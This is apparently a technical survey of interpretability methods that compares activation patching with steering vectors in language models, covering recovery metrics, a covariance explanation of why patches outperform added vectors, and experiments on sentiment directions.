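# Activation patching and steering vectors as tests of whether a direction in a language model carries a concept

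## The two interventions and the claim they are used to test

Activation patching and steering vectors are two ways to change a language model's internal state while it processes text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use both to test whether a model represents a concept, such as positive sentiment or refusal, as a direction in that state. Activation patching replaces the state in a run on one prompt with the state from a run on another. Steering adds the same vector to the state whatever the prompt. The two methods often have different effects, sometimes very different ones, although one might expect roughly the same effect if a single direction carried the concept.

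### From text to margin

Suppose a language model reads two short reviews, "I thought this movie was great" and "I thought this movie was terrible", each followed by the words "Conclusion: This movie is". For each review, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used a longer version of this template to study sentiment.

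The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer computes something from the running vector at every token position and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is the *state* there, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the model GPT-2 XL. Layers also move information between positions through a mechanism called attention, which is how the word "terrible" can influence the state at the final "is", where the model makes its prediction.

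After the last layer, a matrix turns the final position's state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For the two reviews, the scores that matter are those of "good" and "bad". Their difference is the margin:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{good}) - \text{logit}(\text{bad})$$

The difference between two answers' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax shifts every logit by the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most. It ignores anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as information that the next word should be an adjective, and it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. Probabilities respond much less evenly to changes in the logits. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit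 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

### Three edits to a state

The run that an experimenter changes is the *base*, and the run that supplies the replacement is the *source*. Many papers call these runs "corrupted" and "clean". Here the "terrible" review is the base and the "great" review is the source. Their states at the same layer and position are $h_b$ and $h_s$.

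A whole-state patch overwrites one with the other and lets the remaining layers run:

$$h_b \leftarrow h_s = h_b + (h_s - h_b)$$

The right-hand side follows from simple algebra and makes patching easy to compare with steering. The bracketed term is the *pair difference*, so a whole-state patch adds the pair's own difference at full size.

To build a steering vector, experimenters commonly average the pair differences over $N$ pairs of prompts. They then add the average, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the state on any prompt at all:

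$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{s,i} - h_{b,i}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Strengths are hard to compare between papers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, rescales $v$ to length one and then tries strengths from −20 to 20, while others leave $v$ at its original length. States are longer in larger models, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the state's length. Another sensible unit is the natural scale, the size of the change in the model's state between base and source.

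Between the two lies the directional patch. It takes one shared direction, a vector $u$ of length one, and replaces only the state's component along it with the source run's value:

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + \left[u \cdot (h_s - h_b)\right]u$$

The direction $u$ is the same for every pair, but the amount along it comes from each pair. $u$ can be the average difference or a direction learned through training, as in distributed alignment search.

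A state with only two numbers shows how the edits differ. The first number is the state's component along the sentiment direction. The second represents whatever else differs between these two reviews, and this difference varies from pair to pair and averages to zero. Suppose the base state is (−2, 1), the source state is (3, 4), and the average difference over many pairs is (4, 0).

| Edit | What it adds | New state | What depends on the pair |
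|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patch | (5, 3) | (3, 4) | direction and amount |
| Directional patch | (5, 0) | (3, 1) | amount only |
| Steering, strength 1 | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | nothing |

Steering falls short in both coordinates here, and a larger strength would fix only the first. Steering also adds the same amount wherever the state starts. If a review's state is already at 3 along the sentiment direction, the same vector moves it to 7, whereas a directional patch from a source at 3 leaves it unchanged. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this dependence on how much of the behaviour was already present as a major limitation of steering by addition.

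### Where the methods came from

Patching entered language-model research from causal mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In the standard example, a drug affects patients' health directly and also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin, which affects their health too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In one of their examples, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%. To find a neuron's share of that change, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations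 in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, to find the states that determine factual recall. Causal tracing needs three runs, as *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) explains: one on the intact prompt, one with noise on the subject's tokens, and one with the same noise but with a single state restored to its intact value. Most patching now uses a second natural prompt instead of noise, partly because noise sometimes fails to corrupt anything.

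Steering grew out of arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Turner and colleagues applied the idea to the residual stream in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Their method, activation addition, takes two contrasting prompts, subtracts one's state from the other's, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result during other runs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one to reduce noise in the vector, and added the vector at every position after the prompt.

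### Recovery, sufficiency and necessity

To compare the edits one needs a common scale. Recovery is the change in margin that an edit causes, divided by the change that a reference causes, and the usual reference is switching the whole prompt:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the margin is −2 on the "terrible" review and +3 on the "great" one. A whole-state patch that raises the "terrible" review's margin to 2.5 has a recovery of 4.5/5, or 90%. A steering vector that raises it to 0.5 has a recovery of 2.5/5, or 50%. The *gap* is the patch's recovery minus the steering vector's at the same place in the model, which here is 40 percentage points. The same ratio works for other outcomes and has other names. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a model for tabular data, uses it as a "restoration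 score".

Middling recoveries call for some suspicion because damage to the model can also produce them. In this example, an edit that only destroyed the model's information about the film's quality, leaving the logits for "good" and "bad" equal, would bring the margin to zero and score 40%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage tends to lower the logit of the answer that the base run favoured, which raises the margin. They advise checking the two logits separately. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control for the same reason.

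Putting the source state into the base run tests *sufficiency*, whether this state is enough to produce the source behaviour. Putting the base state into the source run tests *necessity*, whether the source behaviour survives without the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that neither result implies the other. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the output, but breaking A alone ruins it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output, but breaking A alone has no effect. Steering normally tests only sufficiency, and the corresponding test of necessity is to remove the direction from the state.

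Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful patch shows only that changing these states shifts the output on average over the tested prompts. Changing other states might shift it too. A claim that these states are necessary is about what would have happened on a particular prompt, so it requires saying what else stays fixed. They regard running the swap in both directions as only a practical step towards establishing necessity.

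in place of "I thought" would already be a different prompt, and a result on one wording need not hold on the other.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies both methods. It is the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase by the end of 2025, including 447 from that year. Smith's 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that networks use are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Evidence since then has gone against the strong form, such as the finding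 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

By contrast, Lee and colleagues point out that hardly anything could refute the weak form, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some" it covers. They propose that every claim name the model, the place in it, the feature and the set of prompts. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that "sentiment is a direction at layer 12 of this model, on short film reviews".

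The claim that a direction carries a concept can be weak or strong. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists progressively stronger properties. In the weak form, the state's value along the direction only correlates with the concept in some contexts. A stronger form requires the same direction to work in every context, and a still stronger one requires the concept to intensify steadily as the state moves along the direction. Steering with a fixed vector relies on both of these stronger properties, whereas a whole-state patch relies on neither because it copies the entire state. The patch would work just as well if sentiment lay on a circle. A successful whole-state patch is therefore evidence about where the information is located, but is not by itself evidence that the information is linear.

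### Four things "the direction carries the concept" can mean

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than what the method had established. The claim that a direction "carries" a concept is easy to over-read in this way because "carries" can mean at least four different things.

The weakest claim is *readout*, that an observer can tell from the state's value along the direction whether the concept is present. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the states. A probe involves no intervention, and as Vig and colleagues noted, a state may coincidentally contain information that the model never uses.

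*Control* means that pushing the state along the direction changes behaviour in the expected way. Steering tests this. For instance, Venkatesh's good-news vector moved at least 92% of neutral prompts towards positive words in each of three small models.

A model *uses* a direction if, without intervention, its later layers respond to the values that ordinary prompts produce along that direction. Researchers can test this by removing the direction or by applying a directional patch, which inserts only values that the model produced on a real prompt. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that the components a probe reads can differ greatly from those the model uses. The study split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller components and ranked them by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped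 by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

Researchers disagree about whether control is evidence of use. Lee and colleagues define a linearly readable feature as causally used if a specified intervention on the state changes the output accordingly, and they count adding a vector as such an intervention. Joshi and colleagues treat a steering vector as a means of controlling the model, since it may mix several concepts or work through a route that the model does not normally take. They require further evidence, such as transfer to new kinds of prompt, before calling it the model's own variable. This stricter view seems right for large strengths, where the edited state may be unlike any that an ordinary prompt produces, but the two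 positions are closer at natural scale.

The strongest claim is *exclusivity*, that nothing else in the state matters for the behaviour. It is tested by patching everything except the direction. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) did this with a subspace of 73 dimensions out of 4,096, on a task where accuracy was 40.0% without examples in the prompt and 66.0% with them. A full patch brought accuracy to 65.5%, recovering 98.1% of the 26-point gap. Patching the subspace alone brought it to 60.5%, recovering 78.8%, and patching only the other 4,023 dimensions recovered nothing. This looks close to exclusivity but falls short of it, because the full patch recovered 19 percentage points more of the gap than the subspace alone. The other dimensions therefore did contribute when the subspace was patched too. Accuracy would also miss any shift in margin too small to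 change an answer.

People who audit models need to know which of the four they have. A monitor that uses a probe to detect deception relies on readout, which must also hold for prompts unlike those the probe was trained on. A developer who adds a vector to make a model refuse dangerous requests relies on control. Someone who deletes a direction and concludes that the behaviour is gone relies on something close to exclusivity. If the behaviour also depends on information elsewhere in the state, it may return on an untested prompt.

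Whole-state patches and steering vectors bear on these claims differently. Replacing the state in the run on "terrible" with the state from "great", at a well-chosen layer and position, may move the margin most of the way to its source value. Patching every position of a layer moves it all the way, since the later layers receive no other input. Adding the average difference over many such pairs at the same layer and position may move the margin only part of the way on the same prompts. This is puzzling because the average is made up only of pair differences, and adding each difference to its own pair's target state is equivalent to a whole-state patch. But in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), steering vectors much larger than the natural scale had strong effects where the patch did almost nothing.

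## Theory: why a replaced state can do more than an added vector

A whole-state patch adds a pair's own difference to the base state, and steering at strength 1 adds the average of such differences. Write $D_i = h_{s,i} - h_{b,i}$ for the difference of pair $i$, and split it into the average $v$ and a remainder $r_i$:

$$D_i = v + r_i, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = 0$$

The remainder is whatever sets one swap apart from the others. For the film reviews, it includes traces of the particular adjective and the sentence around it, and any difference between this pair's shift in sentiment and the average shift. Steering leaves the remainder out. Although the remainders sum to zero, their effects on the margin need not cancel, because the later layers can respond to each remainder differently.

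### The average gap as a covariance

Let $F_i(h)$ be the margin of base run $i$ when its state at the chosen place is $h$ and the model recomputes everything after it. The gradient $w_i$ of this function lists how fast the margin rises as each number in the state increases. A small change $x$ in the state then changes the margin by about $w_i \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. To first order, which means treating the margin as a straight-line function of the state, the two edits have these effects:

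$$\text{patch: } w_i \cdot D_i = w_i \cdot v + w_i \cdot r_i, \qquad \text{vector: } w_i \cdot v$$

On a single pair, the patch therefore does more than the vector by $w_i \cdot r_i$, which can be negative. Averaging over pairs, and using the fact that $v$ is the mean of the $D_i$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot D] - \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot \mathbb{E}[D] = \sum_k \operatorname{Cov}(w_k, D_k) = \operatorname{tr} \operatorname{Cov}(w, D)$$

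where $k$ runs over the numbers in the state. Dividing by the average effect of switching the prompt turns this into the gap in recovery. The first term matches a theorem by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, that the mean effect of a whole-state patch is, to first order, the trace of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[wD^\top]$. Subtracting the effect of the average vector leaves the covariance.

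If the later layers process every context the same way, $w_i$ is the same vector $w$ for every pair, and the average gap is $w \cdot \mathbb{E}[r] = 0$, however large the remainders are. The patch will still have a larger effect than the vector on some prompts and a smaller effect on others, but the two averages are equal. A nonzero average gap therefore requires the differences and the gradients to vary together across pairs.

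Training fits the layers that write to a state and the layers that read from it to the same prompts, so when context changes how a model writes a concept, it may often change how the model reads it to match. The covariance between the two is then positive, and the patch has a larger average effect than the vector. This is not guaranteed, and if the covariance is negative, the vector has the larger average effect.

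For the patch, the accuracy of the straight-line approximation depends on where one takes the gradient. Tanyel and Ayvaz take it halfway between the base and source states, where the second-order error vanishes. They tested the formula in thirteen models at the *readout*, the state after the last layer at the final position. The estimate differed from the patch's exact effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. Attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates many patches at once, takes the gradient at the base state instead. On test sets containing every pair in both directions, its error should be about twice as large as the midpoint estimate's and have the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases. Using the midpoint improves the estimate less for the added vector, because adding the vector generally doesn't produce the source state. The second-order error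 is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H_i r_i$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This error averages to zero if $H_i$ is the same for every pair.

### Example A: a part that the average cannot contain

Suppose that each prompt quotes two reviewers and asks what one of them thought of a film. Switching from base to source changes that reviewer's verdict from bad to good. The first number in a simplified state tracks how positive the text is overall, and the second tracks how much more positive the first reviewer is than the second. If the question is about the first reviewer, the swap raises both numbers by 1. If it is about the second reviewer, the swap raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Suppose also that the later layers take the question into account when they use the second number. Then

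$$w_i = D_i = (1, s_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ equally often}$$

The patch changes the margin by $1 \times 1 + s_i \times s_i = 2$ on every pair. The average difference is $(1, 0)$ because the second entries cancel. Adding it changes the margin by 1, so its recovery is 50%. The covariance formula gives the same gap of 1. The first entry contributes 0 because it never varies, and the second contributes $\operatorname{Cov}(s, s) = 1$.

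Doubling the strength raises the margin by 2 on every prompt, for a recovery of 100%, but doesn't restore the missing part. It also moves the edited state further from the source state. At strength 1 the two differ by $(0, s_i)$, which has length 1, and at strength 2 by $(-1, s_i)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The text now looks twice as positive as it should, while the comparison between the reviewers is still that of the base prompt. The model would therefore give the same answer as before to any question that depended only on that comparison.

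The missing part still lies along a direction shared by all prompts, $(0, 1)$. A directional patch along it changes the margin by $s_i \times s_i = 1$ on every pair, because the source run supplies the right sign. No average vector contains this direction, because the component along it averages to zero. A 50% gap can therefore occur even when the state is made up entirely of broad directions, if the amount or sign along one of them depends on the context. A directional patch along $v$ would not reveal this, because it also recovers only 50% here.

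Giving each prompt another pair's difference tests whether the patch's advantage comes from the match between difference and context. In the example, adding $D_j$ to base state $i$ changes the margin by $1 + s_i s_j$, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't, so the average falls to 1, the same as for the vector. In general, random re-pairing removes the covariance while keeping the size and variety of the edits. If each pair's own difference does better than the vector but re-paired differences don't, the advantage comes from the match.

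### Do later layers read every context the same way?

The formula makes this an empirical question about gradients, and a related quantity already has a name. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, study Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small push on one state changes the states at the last layer. For a direction $x$, they define *context coherence* as

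$$\rho_c(x) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c[G_c x] \rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert G_c x \rVert}$$

where $G_c$ is the Jacobian in context $c$, averaged over the token positions that follow. The ratio is 1 if a push along $x$ has the same result everywhere and 0 if the results cancel. Applied to the margin in example A, it is 1 for $(1, 0)$ and 0 for $(0, 1)$. A prompt that declares "today is opposite day" is their example of something that changes how a model must process every other feature.

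They also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged, and illustrate this with four open language models. This also happens in Example A, where the average gradient is $(1, 0)$ but every actual gradient is $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. A steering vector's mean effect is the product of two averages, and each average may not match the value on any prompt.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) measured how much Jacobians vary with context in Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model with a residual stream. It computed them on 200 Wikipedia passages and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between two passages' Jacobians was only 0.033 at layer 0, rising to 0.161 by layer 32 and 0.537 by layer 56. Reading can therefore depend on context far more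 in early layers than in late ones. But unrelated Wikipedia passages are an extreme case, and Jacobians for prompts built from one template should be much more similar. A Jacobian also covers every direction in the state, whereas the gap depends only on those that affect the margin.

At the readout, the log-probability of "good" minus that of "bad" is the dot product of the final state with a fixed vector, the difference between the two words' output vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the gradient of this quantity therefore has the same direction for every prompt with the same two answers. Only the final normalisation, which rescales the state, makes this inexact. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the gradients of two-answer tasks share almost exactly one direction, so adding the average difference at the readout should leave little average gap on such a task, even if the remainders are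 large.

This changes when the answers vary, as when a model must name the person who receives a gift and each prompt uses different names. Suppose there are $n$ equally common answer pairs, each with its own gradient perpendicular to the others, and $w_i = D_i$ with length 1. A patch gives 1 on each prompt, while the average vector gives $1/n$, so the vector recovers 50% with two answer pairs and 10% with ten. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the two-pair case to show that even the best single direction can recover less than patching the whole state, and their task with twenty names has 43 or 44 answer pairs. Real names don't have perpendicular output vectors, so recovery would fall less steeply. But this kind of gap arises because different prompts need different words, so it would appear even if the model had a perfectly general way of working out who receives the gift.

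### Example B: a gap in answers but not in margins

The average gap can also be zero while the edits produce different answers. Suppose the state is a single number and the gradient is 1 everywhere, so a given change in the state has the same effect in every context. Two pairs have differences of 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. The model gives the target answer when the margin is positive.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Mean change | Answers flipped |
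|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base margin | −0.4 | −1.2 | | |
| After the patch | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| After the average vector | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

The vector recovers 100% of the mean margin change but flips only one of the two answers. It shifts the margin more than necessary in the first pair and too little in the second, whereas the patch gives the larger push to the prompt that starts further from the threshold. Any strength above 1.2 would flip both answers, with a mean recovery above 120%. The problem in this example is the amount added to each prompt, which a directional patch would correct.

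A study that reports only accuracy would find a gap of 50 percentage points here, and one that reports only the mean margin would find none. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using continuous measures to find the components that contribute to a behaviour. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished explanation, since people often care most about whether the model answers correctly. It makes sense to report both measures when comparing a patch with a vector, because a gap that appears only in accuracy can come from mismatched amounts.

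### Curvature, normalisation and attention

The response to an edit is actually nonlinear. If the differences are again 0.5 and 1.5, both base states are 0, and the margin rises one-for-one with the state up to 1 and then stays flat, the patch raises the two margins by 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.75. The average vector raises both by 1, which is a third more. If the margin instead stays flat until the state reaches 1 and then rises one-for-one, the patch raises the margins by 0 and 0.5, and the vector raises neither. Both prompts have the same response curve in each case, so a gap in either direction can arise without any difference in how the model treats the two contexts.

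Normalisation is one source of curvature. Transformers rescale the state to a roughly standard length before each attention or feed-forward step and again before the output, so adding the same vector changes a short state more than a long one. For example, adding $(1, 0)$ to the states $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 10)$ and rescaling both results to length 1 gives a first number of about 0.45 for the short state and 0.10 for the long one. Gemma-2 also passes its final logits through a soft cap, which adds more curvature, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found their first-order estimates less accurate there.

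When steering is strong enough, normalisation all but removes the prompt's effect on the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as one steers every position of a prompt more strongly, the logits approach those that the normalised vector would produce by itself. As strength increases towards that limit, most words' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. The paper's simplified model predicts this pattern, and real models show it too. In the simplified model, the peak comes at a different strength in each context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Part of a measured gap between patching and steering may therefore reflect the strength that the experimenter chose.

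Attention also makes the response nonlinear, because a softmax turns attention scores into weights. Suppose the final position gives 1% of its attention to the word "great". Raising that word's score by 4.6 increases the weight to about 50%, but raising it by half as much increases the weight only to about 9%. A vector with half the patch's effect on the score would cause only about a sixth of the rise in attention.

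In practice, changes in attention weights seem to explain little of a patch's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched whole states at 18,221 places in six models of up to 1 billion parameters, then repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their base values. This still lets information flow between positions, but the patch can no longer change how much each position receives from the others. The patches kept 90% of their total effect. For steering, they cite a similar result by Cheng and colleagues, who froze all attention scores while steering refusal and lost only 8.83% of the performance.

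### Unequal edits and unsuitable vectors

Many comparisons replace states and add vectors at different places. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* used as its reference a patch of the final token's state at one layer and every layer after it. Patching only the first of those layers produced 1.4% of the reference effect in a Qwen model and −1.5% in a Llama model. The reference patch includes the readout, where a replaced state overrides all earlier edits at that position, so it has the same effect as switching the whole prompt. A vector added at one layer is therefore being compared with a much larger intervention than a one-layer patch.

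Patching and steering can also differ in which positions they change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add their vector at every prompt position, while others add it only at the last one. In a model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the base and source states are identical before the first word that differs, so $D_i$ is zero there. Patching therefore leaves those states unchanged, while adding a vector at every position changes them.

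Adding vectors at several layers can also count the same difference more than once. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which models the effect of an instruction in the prompt as a set of edits to the state, distinguishes the difference accumulated by a given layer from the part that layer alone contributes. If one adds the accumulated difference at layers 10, 11 and 12, the difference already present at layer 10 is added three times, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Repeated patching avoids this because each replacement overwrites the last.

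The vector may also be a poor estimate of the average difference. If the remainders are typically twice as long as $v$, the average over 100 independent pairs is still off by about a fifth of $v$'s length. Other ways of building the vector can introduce other errors. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the ideal case in which every pair difference is the same vector. The mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly, but other common methods, such as taking the direction along which the states vary most, often don't.

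Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of assistants to measure how closely individual pair differences agree with their average. Higher agreement predicted more reliable steering. Agreement falls as the remainders grow. For example, if $r_i$ is at right angles to $v$ and twice as long, the cosine between $D_i$ and $v$ is 0.45. Low agreement makes $v$ harder to estimate and spreads out the effects on individual prompts, but it produces an average gap only if the gradients vary with the remainders or the response is curved. We therefore can't tell from low agreement alone why steering fails.

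Finally, the vector may come from data unlike the test prompts. If experimenters use another vector $v'$ instead of the test pairs' average $v$, the first-order gap gains an extra term, $\mathbb{E}[w] \cdot (v - v')$. Only the part of $v - v'$ that lies along the average gradient contributes to this term. This would explain how Braun's vectors from seven types of training prompt could point in clearly different directions and still perform about equally well. The vector in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* came from the average outputs of selected attention heads, not from an average of state differences, so the covariance formula alone cannot account for its gap.

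Each possible cause calls for its own control:

| Possible cause of the gap | Control |
|---|---|
| Match between difference and context | Give each prompt another pair's difference. The average effect should fall to the vector's. |
| Curved response | Add fractions of $D_i$ and of $v$, and check whether the margin changes in proportion. |
| Normalisation | Repeat both edits with the scale factors fixed at their base values. Include the natural scale among the strengths. |
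| Attention | Repeat both edits with all later attention weights fixed at their base values. |
| Different positions or layers | Apply both edits at exactly the same places. |
| Poorly estimated vector | Build it from growing numbers of pairs, and check whether its effect settles. |
| Vector from other data | Rebuild it from the test pairs themselves. |
| Threshold in the measure | Compare the mean margin with the share of answers flipped. |

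A vector rebuilt from the test pairs is useful only for diagnosis, because it is tested on the same prompts it was built from. If adding it has as much effect as replacing the state, the original vector was unsuitable for those prompts, and we need not suppose that they lack a common direction.

### Complete and partial cuts

The patch's own score also needs care, because it is 100% by construction when the patch replaces a *complete cut*, a set of states through which every effect of the prompt on the output must pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz give two kinds. One is the readout. The other is all positions of a single layer, provided that the two prompts have equal length, aligned positions and the same padding, and that each layer's only input is the output of the one before.

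The proof that a patch there has exactly the effect of switching the prompt takes only a few lines. Let $C$ be a complete cut. Everything after $C$ is a fixed function $f$ of the states at $C$, since the weights, the position numbers and the attention mask are the same in both runs. The base margin is $f(C_b)$ and the source margin is $f(C_s)$. Patching replaces $C_b$ with $C_s$, so the patched margin is $f(C_s)$, and

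$$\text{recovery} = \frac{f(C_s) - f(C_b)}{f(C_s) - f(C_b)} = 100\%$$

This argument doesn't depend on how the model represents anything, so the result would hold even for an untrained network with random weights, as long as its margins on the two prompts differ. A recovery of 100% at a complete cut is therefore a good test of the patching code, but it isn't evidence about any direction. The gap between the patch and the vector at such a cut is 100% minus the vector's recovery, so if a study reports 100% for the patch and 50% for the vector, only the 50% is a finding.

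A patch at a complete cut also copies the model's mistakes, so its accuracy equals the model's own accuracy on the source prompts. Median accuracy on those prompts ranged from 93% to 97% across Tanyel and Ayvaz's models. A strong enough vector could push the prompts the model gets wrong over the threshold and achieve higher accuracy than the patch, without representing the concept any better than the model does.

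Most published patches replace only a *partial cut*, such as one position in one layer, so information from the base prompt can still reach the output by other routes. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, two versions of a film review differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, a patch of just one of these words has only about half the effect of a whole-layer patch, since the other word keeps its state from the base run.

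A partial patch can also recover nothing at a position that matters if too little of the required information has reached it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds only to the two words together. If the base prompt consists of two random words, restoring the initial state of just one word has no effect. After the head has copied "Nobel", restoring the state at the second position alone is enough to recover "Prize".

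A partial patch can also restore more than 100% of the full effect. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions of the film reviews restored 120.3% at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. This happened in only one of the seven models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. One possible cause is components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. A patch that restores the helpful components but leaves the opposing ones in their base state will overshoot.

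At a partial cut, the patch's effect can't be known in advance and has to be measured, which makes it the natural baseline for a vector added at the same place. Suppose that a patch recovers 9% and a vector 6%. The difference is only 3 percentage points, but it is a third of what the state at that place contributes. Where the patch recovers almost nothing, the ratio of the vector's effect to the patch's becomes meaningless. A vector or a trained direction may still have a large effect there, but not by recreating the source state, which has almost no effect at that place.

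## Experiments that run both interventions on the same prompts

To measure the gap, an experiment must patch and steer the same kind of prompt pair at the same place in the model, and score both edits with the same margin. Many papers use both methods, but few do this, because they usually use patching to find a promising layer and steering to show that the layer allows some control. Venkatesh, for instance, patched pairs such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and "I just received an email about my PhD program today", but added the resulting vector to unrelated neutral sentences, including one about borrowing a library book. The library sentence has no good-news version, so recovery can't be calculated without a source run to compare with.

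Two other papers use both interventions but do not make this comparison. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested steering vectors on 12 tasks in six models, but patched states between runs that contained a steering vector. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models long strings of letters from a random process with hidden states. They located the subspace where each model tracks the probabilities of those states, then both patched it and steered it. Either edit left the models' predictions about as good as before, whereas inserting an unrelated point made them much worse. The steering edit, however, added a vector computed separately for each input, not a fixed steering vector.

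In the studies that allow a comparison, a shared edit sometimes recovers part of what the patch recovers, sometimes all of it, and sometimes far more.

### A shared direction recovers part of the effect

Tigges and colleagues published an early example in 2023. Each of their template reviews contained an adjective and a verb, either both positive or both negative. At each layer of Pythia-1.4b, they averaged the states at positive adjectives, subtracted the average at negative ones, and used the difference for directional patching on reviews with new adjectives. Their code patches every position of a layer, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, so a whole-state patch would score exactly 100%.

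They repeated the test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film-review sentences with human ratings. They removed the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified, and made 460 pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens.

| Direction patched | Template reviews: margin recovered | Template reviews: answers flipped | Real reviews: margin recovered | Real reviews: answers flipped |
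|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Weights of a linear probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The random direction has almost no effect, so the model must be responding to something in the mean difference. But patching the mean difference recovers less than patching the whole state, by 26 percentage points on the templates and 72 on the real reviews. Since directional patching takes the right amount from each pair, the shortfall must come from the rest of the state. A fixed vector would also get the amounts wrong, but the study doesn't report recovery for one. Adding multiples of a sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing review did make the continuations steadily more negative, but the study shows this only through examples of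 text.

The 73.9% is somewhat inflated, because each figure in the table comes from the layer that worked best. The template test also seems to have been small. All its flip rates are multiples of 1/22 (81.8% is 18/22), which suggests that it used 22 test pairs or a small multiple of that. If it used 22, a single pair would change a flip rate by about 4.5 points.

The drop on real reviews is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. Two template reviews differ only in their adjective and verb, while two treebank phrases may have nothing in common but their length. The answer words also changed, from descriptions such as "great" and "terrible" to the labels "Positive" and "Negative", but the direction still came from adjectives in the template. Some of the missing 72 points may be sentiment information that depends on context, and some may be lost because a direction fitted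 to one kind of text transfers poorly to another. Recomputing the direction from treebank pairs would help separate these two effects. Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or just the main component shared by several more specific ones.

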